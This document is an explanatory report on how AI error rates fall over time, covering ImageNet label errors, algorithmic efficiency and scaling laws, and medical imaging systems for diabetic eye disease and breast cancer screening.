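Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set. They trained seven annotators, rewrote unclear category definitions and let the annotators consult suggestions from AI models. They found that about 12% of the official labels were wrong, including 3.8% on photographs that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another, labelled as a Saharan horned viper, shows a sidewinder, and the annotators traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

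A third of the photographs show objects from more than one category. Earlier relabelling projects put this share between 11% and 22%, so the estimate depends on how carefully annotators look. The annotators were not experts on animals either, and some of the new labels may also be wrong.

A program that recognised every object perfectly, but named one valid object at random when a photograph showed several, would match the test's official label only about 75% of the time, even if no photograph had more than two valid labels. To reach 91%, a program must also learn which object the official label usually names.

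The next table shows how often four of the models in the 2026 test answered correctly. The last two columns cover photographs with a single valid label. Volkov and colleagues divided these photographs by whether that label matched the official one.

| Model | Official labels | Corrected labels | Official label right | Official label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% | 35.6% |
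| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | 96.0% | 36.3% |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7% | 89.0% | 94.2% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 46.1% |

Correcting the labels raises GPT-5.4's score by five points but hardly changes EVA-02's. On images whose official label is wrong, GPT-5.4 is more accurate than EVA-02, which suggests that EVA-02 has learned some of the labellers' mistakes.

A calculation from the same results supports this. Annotators rejected the official label for 4,150 of the 48,114 test photographs. EVA-02 matched the official label about 43,940 times, but at most 42,570 of those matches can be on photographs with a valid label, so at least 1,370 are on photographs with a rejected one. EVA-02 therefore gave the rejected label for at least 33% of those 4,150 photographs, even though it had 1,000 labels to choose from. In some of these cases, the annotators may have been wrong and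 EVA-02 right.

Learning the labellers' habits may also explain how models passed an early predicted limit on accuracy. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) argued that ResNet's 3.6% top-5 error was probably near the limit, since many of the remaining errors reflected the labellers' preferences, such as labelling a picture by a tiny detail or its background. But the 2017 winner made 37% fewer errors than ResNet.

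*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) estimated how many top-5 errors were real by showing people the photographs marked as misclassified, together with the program's guesses. Counting the guesses they found reasonable as correct lowered one ResNet's error rate from 6.44% to between 1.4% and 1.9%. The paper calls ImageNet almost solved by the top-5 measure and gives this as the reason for the slowdown. But people tend to accept a suggested label, which is how many of the faulty labels got into ImageNet, so the true error rate was probably somewhat higher.

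### How much of the flattening comes from the test

Faulty and ambiguous labels explain most of the errors that the best models still make. In the 2026 test, EVA-02's answer differed from the official label on about 4,170 photographs. In about 1,390 of these, or one third, the official label was valid and EVA-02's answer was also wrong by the corrected labels. In the rest, annotators had rejected the official label or EVA-02 had named another object that was in the photograph.

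Problems with the labels do not explain all of the slowdown. On photographs whose only valid label is the official one, the error rate was 4.0% for EfficientNet-L2 and 3.1% for EVA-02. At that rate, errors would halve about once a decade, much more slowly than between 2015 and 2017. The annotators may have missed some wrong labels in this group, especially where species look alike.

Testing models on new photographs also reveals weaknesses that their scores on the old ones don't show. Researchers built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by closely following the original collection process. Shankar and colleagues compared people with models on the 590 categories that are objects rather than living things. People were 4 percentage points more accurate than the best model on the original photographs and 11 points more accurate on the new ones. If people found the two sets equally hard, the best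 model's accuracy was about 7 points lower on the new set. The model didn't lose these points by giving valid answers that differed from the official label, because Shankar and colleagues accepted any valid label.

Scores that use ImageNetV2's own labels may exaggerate the loss. Volkov and colleagues looked at photographs on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g gave the same answer. That answer differed from the corrected label on 4.7% of these photographs in the original set, and from the official label on 11.2% in ImageNetV2. Volkov and colleagues estimate from this difference that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 photographs have wrong labels. The estimate assumes that the two models are as reliable on ImageNetV2 as on the original set, which the comparison with people gives some reason to doubt.

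Volkov and colleagues also cropped individual objects from the original photographs, keeping as much of the surroundings as they could without including another labelled object. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% on whole photographs to 77.8% on these 38,628 crops. When they cropped tightly around every labelled object, it fell to 58.0%, although some of those objects are so small that people also need the surroundings to recognise them. EVA-02 is close to the limit of the standard test, but it could still improve considerably at recognising single objects.

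## The computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy

The best programs are now so near the limits of ImageNet that their scores barely improve. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring how much computation it takes to train a network to a fixed accuracy. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that this amount halved every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated a halving time of about nine months, with a wide margin of error. Error rates can also fall exponentially, but only while developers keep multiplying the computation they use.

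### AlexNet's accuracy at a lower cost

Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, trained their own copy of AlexNet. Its top-5 accuracy was 79.1%, below the 83.6% of the contest entry. They also trained later networks with public code and counted the arithmetic operations each one needed to reach at least 79.1%. They calculated each count by multiplying the operations per photograph by the number of photographs and the number of epochs (passes through the training set).

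The table shows the networks that set a record for efficiency. An entry below 1 means the network needed more computation per epoch than AlexNet.

| Network | Year | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in operations per epoch | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
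| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made chips about 11 times as efficient. Combined with the 44-fold gain, that would have made it roughly 480 times cheaper to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold gain to several design changes, including sparser connections between layers and the residual blocks that ResNet introduced.

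Calculated from the years in the table, the halving time rose from about 11 months in 2012–2014 to about 16 months in 2014–2017 and about 22 months in 2017–2019. The table gives dates only to the nearest year, so this is weak evidence of a slowdown. The computation used by networks designed for higher accuracy may also be a poor estimate of the minimum needed to match AlexNet.

The total also depends on details of the training. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold and the halving time would have lengthened to about 18 months. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the later networks' learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) shrank during training, but kept AlexNet's original schedule. The change often made the later networks look two to four times as efficient.

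The pace was similar for a higher target. The computation needed to match ResNet-50's 92.9% top-5 accuracy fell tenfold in about four years, halving every 17 months. Neither this figure nor the 44-fold gain for AlexNet includes the computation saved by inventing the network that set the target. Matching AlexNet with the methods of 2011, for example, might have taken an enormous amount of computation.

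### A statistical estimate from 124 networks

Erdil and Besiroglu did not retrain anything. They collected the published top-1 accuracy of 124 networks on ImageNet, with the year, the number of training images and an estimate of the training compute. They then fitted a formula in which accuracy P is the product of two logistic curves:

P = σ(C) · σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C = α₁ + α_year · (year − 2012) + α_compute · ln(compute)

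D = β₁ + β_year · (year − 2012) + β_data · ln(images)

C stands for effective computation and D for effective data. The yearly terms represent better algorithms, which let a network achieve more with the same resources. Compute and images are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The fitted values of α₁ and β₁ then give an accuracy of 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to AlexNet's actual accuracy of about 63%. Because the formula multiplies the two factors, unlimited computation would raise the accuracy only to 86% if the data and the year stayed the same.

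The halving time comes from comparing two of the coefficients. A year of research adds 0.159 to C. Doubling the computation adds 0.154 × 0.69, or 0.107. Research therefore takes 0.107/0.159 of a year, about eight months, to add as much as doubling the computation does. The published figure of 8.95 months is an average over many refits of the formula, and its 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months.

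The interval is wide because 124 networks are few for a formula with this many unknowns. Newer networks usually also had more computation and data, which makes the three influences hard to separate. Erdil and Besiroglu measured the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from their own dataset and fitting the formula to each. In 2% to 5% of samples, depending on the exact formula, the best fit had very different coefficients that explained the data about equally well. The halving time is also a ratio of two uncertain numbers, and it becomes very long when the estimated yearly gain is small. Most papers don't report total training compute, so it has to be estimated, and errors in those estimates add to the uncertainty.

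Erdil and Besiroglu had too little data to test whether the rate of algorithmic progress changed, so they assumed it was constant. Their nine-month figure is therefore an average pace, and it is not evidence that the computation needed fell exponentially.

The halving time also depends on the target accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60%, 6.7 months for 80% and only 0.67 months for 88%. Old methods would have needed a nearly unlimited amount of computation to reach 88%, so small improvements in method save a great deal of it. The choice of target explains little of the gap between Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate and Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest it is part of the reason, because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, but their formula gives less than eight months for a target that easy. The 16-month estimate is within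 Erdil and Besiroglu's interval anyway.

Other estimates are similar. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) found that three years of better algorithms were equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power on ImageNet, which implies a halving time of about 11 months. Erdil and Besiroglu extended the same dataset, so the two estimates aren't independent. For general-purpose AI models, Epoch AI reported gains in algorithmic efficiency that were higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

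The formula can also be used to estimate how much algorithms, compute and data each contributed to past progress, but the shares depend on the order in which one updates them. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore average over all possible orders, a method known as the Shapley value. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, better algorithms account for 65% of the improvement and more compute for 35%. From ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later network trained on much more data, algorithms account for 25%, compute for 50% and data for 25%. Across all their comparisons, algorithms and compute mattered about equally, with algorithms more important in the early years.

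### How a power law produces exponential decline

Cheaper training lowers error rates only if developers use the savings to train better networks. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to networks of many sizes, describe how much the error falls as compute grows. The common form for image recognition is a power law with a floor:

E = E_floor + a · C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, a and b are positive constants, and E_floor is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. If compute grows by a factor g every year, then C = C₀ · g^t after t years, and

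E − E_floor = a · C₀^(−b) · g^(−bt)

The right-hand side shrinks by the same factor, g^(−b), every year, so the part of the error above the floor falls exponentially. Its halving time is

h = 1 / (b · log₂ g)

If b is 0.3 and compute grows fivefold a year, close to the pace for frontier AI models between 2010 and 2024, the halving time is 1/(0.3 × 2.32), or about 1.4 years. Better algorithms shorten it because they work like additional compute. The table shows the halving time when compute grows more slowly, with and without the algorithmic progress found in the two ImageNet studies.

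| Growth in training compute | No better algorithms | Requirement halves every 16 months | Requirement halves every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 1.4 years | 1.1 years | 0.9 years |
| Doubling every year | 3.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |
| Doubling every two years | 6.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.8 years |
| No growth | No decline | 4.4 years | 2.5 years |

The decline is exponential only because compute grows exponentially. With b at 0.3, each halving of the error above the floor takes about ten times as much compute. If developers added the same amount of compute every year and algorithms stayed the same, the first year's error above the floor would halve by year 10 and halve again only by year 100.

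As with wrong labels, the floor makes progress appear to slow even when the part of the error above it halves at regular intervals.

### Where the power law holds

Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, measured how error changes with compute in vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. They varied the network size from 5 million to 2 billion parameters and the training set from 1 million to 3 billion images. The lowest error at each level of compute followed a power law over more than a hundredfold range of compute. Small networks at the low end of compute did better than the power law predicts, because even a trivial program gets some answers right. The largest networks began to do worse than it predicts at the high end.

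Staying on the curve requires larger networks as well as longer training, because a network of fixed size gains less and less from further training. Zhai and colleagues measured how well the second-largest network in their study could learn ImageNet's categories from only ten examples each. Training it ten times as long, from 120,000 to 1.2 million steps, cut its error rate from 23.6% to 16.7%. A tenfold increase from 400,000 to 4 million steps cut it only from 18.7% to 15.7%.

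A shortage of data can stop progress too. On the same test, a medium-sized network trained on 30 million images reached 72.2% accuracy after 400,000 steps, then dropped to 67.2% after 4 million steps. The same network reached 81.5% with 3 billion images. The smallest networks hardly benefited from the extra data. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) describes the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs: error falls roughly as a power of the network's size, then levels off at a value that depends on the amount of data. More images may therefore reduce an error rate that seems to have reached its minimum.

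The example's value of b, 0.3, is optimistic for ImageNet. At high accuracies, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula becomes the sum of two power laws, one for compute with an exponent of 0.154 and one for data with an exponent of 0.063. If compute grew fivefold each year and algorithms did not improve, the part of the error that depends on compute would halve every 2.8 years. Halving the part that depends on data would take about 60,000 times as many images, though the data exponent is among the less certain results.

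### The argument from diminishing returns

The same formulas can also be read much less favourably. If b is 0.3, ten years of fivefold annual growth multiply compute by almost 10 million but divide the error above the floor by only 125. Chips that double in efficiency every two years would provide a factor of 32 over that period, so developers would have to make up the remaining factor of about 300,000 by buying more chips, running them longer or improving their algorithms.

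Thompson and colleagues estimated from published results that halving the error on ImageNet takes roughly 500 times as much computation per pass through the network, with a 95% interval of about 130 to 15,000 times. When they measured computation by the hardware used for training, the increase was around 16,000 times.

Thompson and colleagues also point out that developers had sustained progress mainly by running more machines for longer. AlexNet needed only two graphics processors, but NoisyStudent, a leading image recognition network of 2019, trained on about 1,000 of Google's specialised chips for six days. They conclude that progress along these lines will become unaffordable unless researchers find much more efficient methods.

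Their estimates rest on a scattered set of networks, many of which perform far below the best possible for their compute, and computation per pass explains only 43% of the variation in performance. Their own figure for algorithmic progress also weakens the conclusion. If every three years of research improves performance as much as a tenfold increase in compute, better algorithms can supply some of the required growth without more hardware. That rate is still too slow to sustain the earlier pace, because compute in the largest systems grew about tenfold every year from 2012 to 2019.

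*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to data. It studies models such as CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions on the web. CLIP can then match a photograph to one of several category names without being given labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The name suggests that the model can recognise things it never saw in training.

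Udandarao and colleagues listed 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets and counted how often each appeared in both a picture and its caption in the training data. Across 34 models, including some that generate images, performance rose linearly with the logarithm of that count. Going from 100 examples of a concept to 1,000 improved performance about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, although the second step takes ten times as many new pictures.

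Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models did better on common concepts because more of the training pictures for those concepts resembled the test pictures. They removed the 50 million most similar pictures from a set of 200 million and found the same kind of line, at lower accuracy. They found it again in models trained entirely on artificial pictures and captions. They also built a test of 290 rare concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The 40 CLIP models they tried scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. Some of the gap may exist because rare species are hard to tell apart, whatever the amount of data.

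Larger models narrowed the gap, gaining about 1.6 points on the rare concepts for each point they gained on ImageNet. This suggests that accuracy on rare concepts depends on more than the number of examples.

We can't tell from a straight line on this scale whether errors fall exponentially over time. If the number of examples grew by a constant factor each year, accuracy would rise by a constant number of points. The error rate might then fall from 50% to 40%, 30% and 20%, a larger proportional drop each year. The line must eventually bend, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. A power law with a small exponent looks almost the same as the straight line in the middle of the range, but it levels off, and with the same growth in examples, errors would fall exponentially.

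The optimistic and pessimistic readings are compatible, because errors can halve at regular intervals while each halving requires many times more computation than the one before. The disagreement is about how long inputs such as computation can keep growing and how much better methods can replace them.

### Scaling results from 2025 and 2026

The accuracy gained from a given amount of compute can depend on the model. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP with MaMMUT, which also learns to write captions. CLIP was more accurate at low levels of compute, but MaMMUT overtook it at around 10²⁰ operations. At a level of compute beyond those tested, the fitted curves predict a zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet of 79.6% for CLIP and 81.6% for MaMMUT, or about 10% fewer errors. Giving CLIP 21%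 more compute would raise its accuracy only to 80.0%.

The choice of data also matters. Nezhurina and colleagues trained both kinds of model on three collections of about 1.4 billion captioned pictures each, and the models trained on one collection, DFN, did better than those trained on the other two. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) had already found that CLIP models with the same design scale differently on different training data. *Model Steering* (2025) reports that using an existing model to guide the training of a new one makes ImageNet error fall more steeply with compute, although its curves come from only a few training runs.

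These curves matched one result closely but overestimated another. A CLIP model trained with the compute assumed in the 79.6% prediction had scored 79.2%, well within the margin of error. The prediction for a larger run of MaMMUT was 82.0%, with an interval from 81.5% to 82.6%, but the model that Nezhurina and colleagues released scored 80.3%. The shortfall may have occurred because the prediction assumed mostly new pictures, while the actual run went through its 1.4 billion pictures about nine times. If so, the limited supply of useful data was already holding back accuracy.

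Some errors barely decrease with scale. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) examines models that answer questions about images and varies the compute they use while answering, rather than during training. Of the 5,392 cases that the paper classes as limited by a ceiling, 85% still had accuracy below 20% in the quarter of settings with the most compute. These cases were selected because they resisted improvement, so the figure doesn't measure how common such errors are, but it does show that a smooth average curve can include many individual cases that barely improve with more compute.

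## Systems that detect eye disease and breast cancer

Medical imaging has no equivalent of ImageNet. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, researchers in different specialties usually test their models on different datasets, which makes the results hard to compare. Medical training sets are also smaller. MAIRA-2, a radiology model, was trained on about 1.4 million chest X-rays, while DINOv3, a general vision model, was trained on 1.7 billion photographs.

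Programs that look for a single disease have advanced from laboratory studies to clinical trials. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 29% more breast cancers and reduced radiologists' reading by 44%. The published results do not give a reliable halving time for errors, because the patients, the definition of disease and the threshold differ between studies. The number of AI devices authorised each year in the United States has doubled about every 2.3 years, but that number does not measure accuracy.

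### Google's 2016 study of diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but treatment works well if it starts early. Doctors therefore advise people with diabetes to have their retinas photographed regularly. A trained reader checks the pictures for bleeding, tiny bulges in the vessels and other signs of damage.

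In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a convolutional neural network at Google to detect the disease in photographs of the retina. The network learned from 128,175 photographs, each graded three to seven times by members of a panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees. When the team trained the network on smaller subsets of these photographs, accuracy stopped improving at around 60,000.

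The team then tested the network on two other collections of pictures, EyePACS-1 from screening in the United States and Messidor-2 from French hospitals. At least seven ophthalmologists graded each picture, and the majority decided whether the patient had disease serious enough to need a specialist. The table shows the results at two thresholds.

| Test set | Threshold chosen for | Sensitivity | Specificity |
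|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS-1 | Few false alarms | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| EyePACS-1 | Few missed cases | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Messidor-2 | Few false alarms | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| Messidor-2 | Few missed cases | 96.1% | 93.9% |

On EyePACS-1, changing the threshold cut the share of missed cases from 9.7% to 2.5%, almost two halvings, with no change in the program. It also raised false alarms from 1.9% to 6.6% of healthy patients.

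### Diabetic eye disease in the clinic

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested a different program, IDx-DR, on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. It had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018, and IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) describes it as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system, meaning no doctor has to read the picture.

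Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied Google's program at 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses took the photographs, often in rooms they could not darken properly. In the first six months the program rejected 21% of 1,838 pictures as too poor to grade. Nurses then had to retake the picture or send the patient to a specialist elsewhere, even if they could see no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays. Researchers usually leave out ungradable pictures when they calculate sensitivity and specificity, so those figures don't reflect any of these problems.

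Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) studied 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. On the pictures it could grade, the program detected sight-threatening disease with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. Retina specialists who read the same pictures had a sensitivity of 84.8% and nearly the same specificity.

Other programs did much worse outside the laboratory. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) tested seven programs from five companies on 311,604 retinal photographs of American veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and most of the programs were no better than the human readers. Buyers could not have predicted this spread from the developers' own tests, which used different patients and cameras.

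More recent results come from southern India, where Google's program has screened patients at 45 sites. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) had American ophthalmologists regrade the pictures of a random sample of about 1% of these patients. The program detected 97.0% of severe cases, with a specificity of 96.4%. About 13% of the sampled patients had pictures too poor to grade.

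The program missed 9.7% of cases in the 2016 laboratory test and 3.0% in Indian clinics, but the 2016 test also counted moderate disease, which is harder to see than severe disease, and used a different threshold. The Indian study is good evidence that the program works in practice, but it provides little evidence of how much the program has improved.

AI screening can also help patients without any gain in accuracy. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an AI eye exam during a regular clinic visit or to a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group.

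### Reading old mammograms

Breast cancer screening relies on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. In many European countries, two radiologists read each one independently. Nearly all the women screened are healthy, so radiologists find no sign of cancer in most of the hundreds of mammograms they read each week, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

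In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020) tested a Google program on old mammograms from 25,856 British and 3,097 American women. They compared its decisions with the radiologists' original decisions, and used later biopsies to establish who had cancer. In the American set, the program's rate of missed cancers was 9.4 percentage points lower than the radiologists', and its rate of false alarms was 5.7 points lower. In the British set, its rates were only 2.7 and 1.2 points lower than those of the first of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. The program did about as well as the two British radiologists' joint decision.

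The size of the program's advantage therefore depended heavily on who it was compared with. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

Comparing the program with radiologists' past decisions also does not clearly favour either side. If the program flagged a cancer that the radiologists had missed, the study counted this as correct only if the cancer was found during follow-up. The study could not show how radiologists would behave if they could see the program's output.

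### The Swedish MASAI trial

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists to check.

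*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, which concern interval cancers, those found between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. The group sizes in the table come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the detection rates and workload come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

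| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The gain in detection became clear only when all the women were included in the analysis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical work, reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 participants found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

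The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this difference may be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they narrowly did.

The rates in the table correspond to about 75 more cancers found at screening in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Radiologists would have found some of them a round later. Others might never have harmed the woman, so finding them was overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The rise in sensitivity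 also came from invasive cancers, not from in-situ ones, which are more often harmless. But overdiagnosed cancers would also be small and without spread, so results from later screening rounds are needed to settle the question.

Only known cancers count towards sensitivity, so detecting an additional slow-growing cancer raises it even if the number of interval cancers doesn't fall. With the other group's rate of interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Roughly two thirds of the improvement comes from cancers that no one would otherwise have known about at that point.

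Radiologists who used AI also found more cancers in ordinary practice. In the German study, which covered 463,094 women at 12 screening sites, they found 17.6% more. However, they chose when to use it, so the examinations with and without AI may have differed in other ways.

### Three halving times from the same two versions

The MASAI results compare reading with and without AI in the same period, so they don't measure change over time. The trial also used version 1.7 of the AI program Transpara, which already had a successor by the time the interval cancer results appeared.

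*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fixed benchmark because it compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018. The sample included 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 200 interval cancers. The table shows how many of these cancers did not get the highest risk score from each version. Its halving times assume 3.7 years between the versions, from April 2021, when MASAI began using version 1.7, to December 2024, when version 2.1 became available to clinics.

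| Cancers without the highest score | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening (737) | 95 | 48 | 3.7 years |
| Interval cancers (200) | 110 | 111 | None |
| Both together (937) | 205 | 159 | 10 years |

So the same two versions, tested on the same pictures, give a halving time of under four years, ten years or no halving. False alarms rose slightly between the versions, from 9.6% to 10.1% of the examinations without cancer.

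The shortest halving time is also the least informative, because radiologists had already found all 737 of the cancers it is based on. A program can improve on this group by agreeing with radiologists more often. That has some value, since individual radiologists overlook cancers too. Of the 58 cancers that moved up to the highest score, 23 had looked suspicious to one radiologist but not to the other. To find cancers that both radiologists miss, however, a program has to improve on the interval cancers, and version 2.1 gained 23 of those and lost 24.

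Many interval cancers may be impossible to see on the earlier mammogram. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, report that radiologists who re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women found no visible sign of cancer in 69% of them. The share was 41% in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, which covers 46 cancers and a three-dimensional form of mammography. Some of these tumours had probably not started to grow, or were too small to leave a trace. Such pictures may lack the information a program would need to detect the cancer.

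Nobody knows exactly where this limit lies. Both versions of Transpara gave the highest score to about 45% of the interval cancers but to only about 10% of all examinations. The earlier pictures therefore often show some sign of risk, even when both radiologists considered them normal.

### Experts who disagree

Wrong labels limit the scores on ImageNet, but a careful person can usually work out what a photograph shows. Experts examining a retinal image, however, can disagree about whether a small red dot is a damaged vessel or a speck of dirt on the lens.

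Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2018), in *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards*, asked retina specialists to discuss the pictures they disagreed on until they reached a common answer. Against this stricter standard, a majority vote of ophthalmologists had a sensitivity of only 83.8%. The 2016 study had used a majority vote, with more voters, as its answer key. A program that reproduced the ophthalmologists' vote would miss about 16% of the cases that the specialists agreed on after discussion, and a program graded against that vote would score lower whenever it correctly disagreed.

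Disagreements arose most often because readers had overlooked tiny bulges in the vessels. After the team tuned the program on a small number of the agreed answers and gave it sharper images, its sensitivity was 97.1% and its specificity 92.3%, with part of that progress coming from more accurate reference answers.

A biopsy shows whether a woman has breast cancer much more reliably than a vote does, but doctors biopsy only women already suspected of having cancer. For everyone else, researchers wait to see whether cancer appears, and the result depends on how long they wait. McKinney and colleagues counted cancers that appeared within 39 months in Britain and 27 months in the United States, while the Norwegian study stopped at 24 months. With a longer wait, more of the women the program judged healthy are counted as missed cases, so its error rate rises even though its answers are the same.

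### Losing accuracy at a new hospital

A program can also learn things about a hospital that are unrelated to disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays and tested them on new patients at the same hospitals and on patients at other hospitals. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect.

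A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland had an AUC of 93.1% on new patients from those two places, but 81.5% at Indiana University. The shortfall from a perfect score grew from 6.9 to 18.5 points, which would undo about one and a half halvings of that shortfall.

The cause was partly a shortcut based on which hospital an X-ray came from. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with only about 1% of those from the NIH. Networks could identify the hospital from the image alone with more than 99.9% accuracy. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 86.1%, but this shortcut didn't help with the X-rays from Indiana.

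Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the pneumonia rates in the two training hospitals' data. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on patients in Indiana as on patients from the training hospitals. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, the network's score rose on the training hospitals' patients but not on Indiana's. A network can therefore score higher on a hospital's own test set without getting any better at detecting pneumonia.

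Programs don't always lose accuracy at outside hospitals. The networks did significantly worse there in three of five comparisons. McKinney and colleagues trained a version of their program only on British mammograms, and the share of cancers it missed was still 8.1 percentage points lower than the American radiologists' share. But a developer can't know in advance whether a program will lose accuracy, and a series of results from different hospitals reflects changes in the patients and equipment as well as in the program.

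### Counting authorised devices

People who describe medical AI as growing exponentially often point to the FDA's public list of authorised AI devices, which was last updated on September 4, 2026, according to the agency's *CDRH New* page. The yearly figures from 2016 onward and all the cumulative totals below come from IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that counted the entries by decision date. They match the totals for each period in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026). The 2015 figure comes from Stanford HAI.

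| Year | Authorised that year | Total since 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6 | 42 |
| 2016 | 18 | 60 |
| 2017 | 27 | 87 |
| 2018 | 65 | 152 |
| 2019 | 80 | 232 |
| 2020 | 114 | 346 |
| 2021 | 129 | 475 |
| 2022 | 162 | 637 |
| 2023 | 226 | 863 |
| 2024 | 235 | 1,098 |
| 2025 | 335 | 1,433 |
| 2026, to June 29 | 181 | 1,614 |

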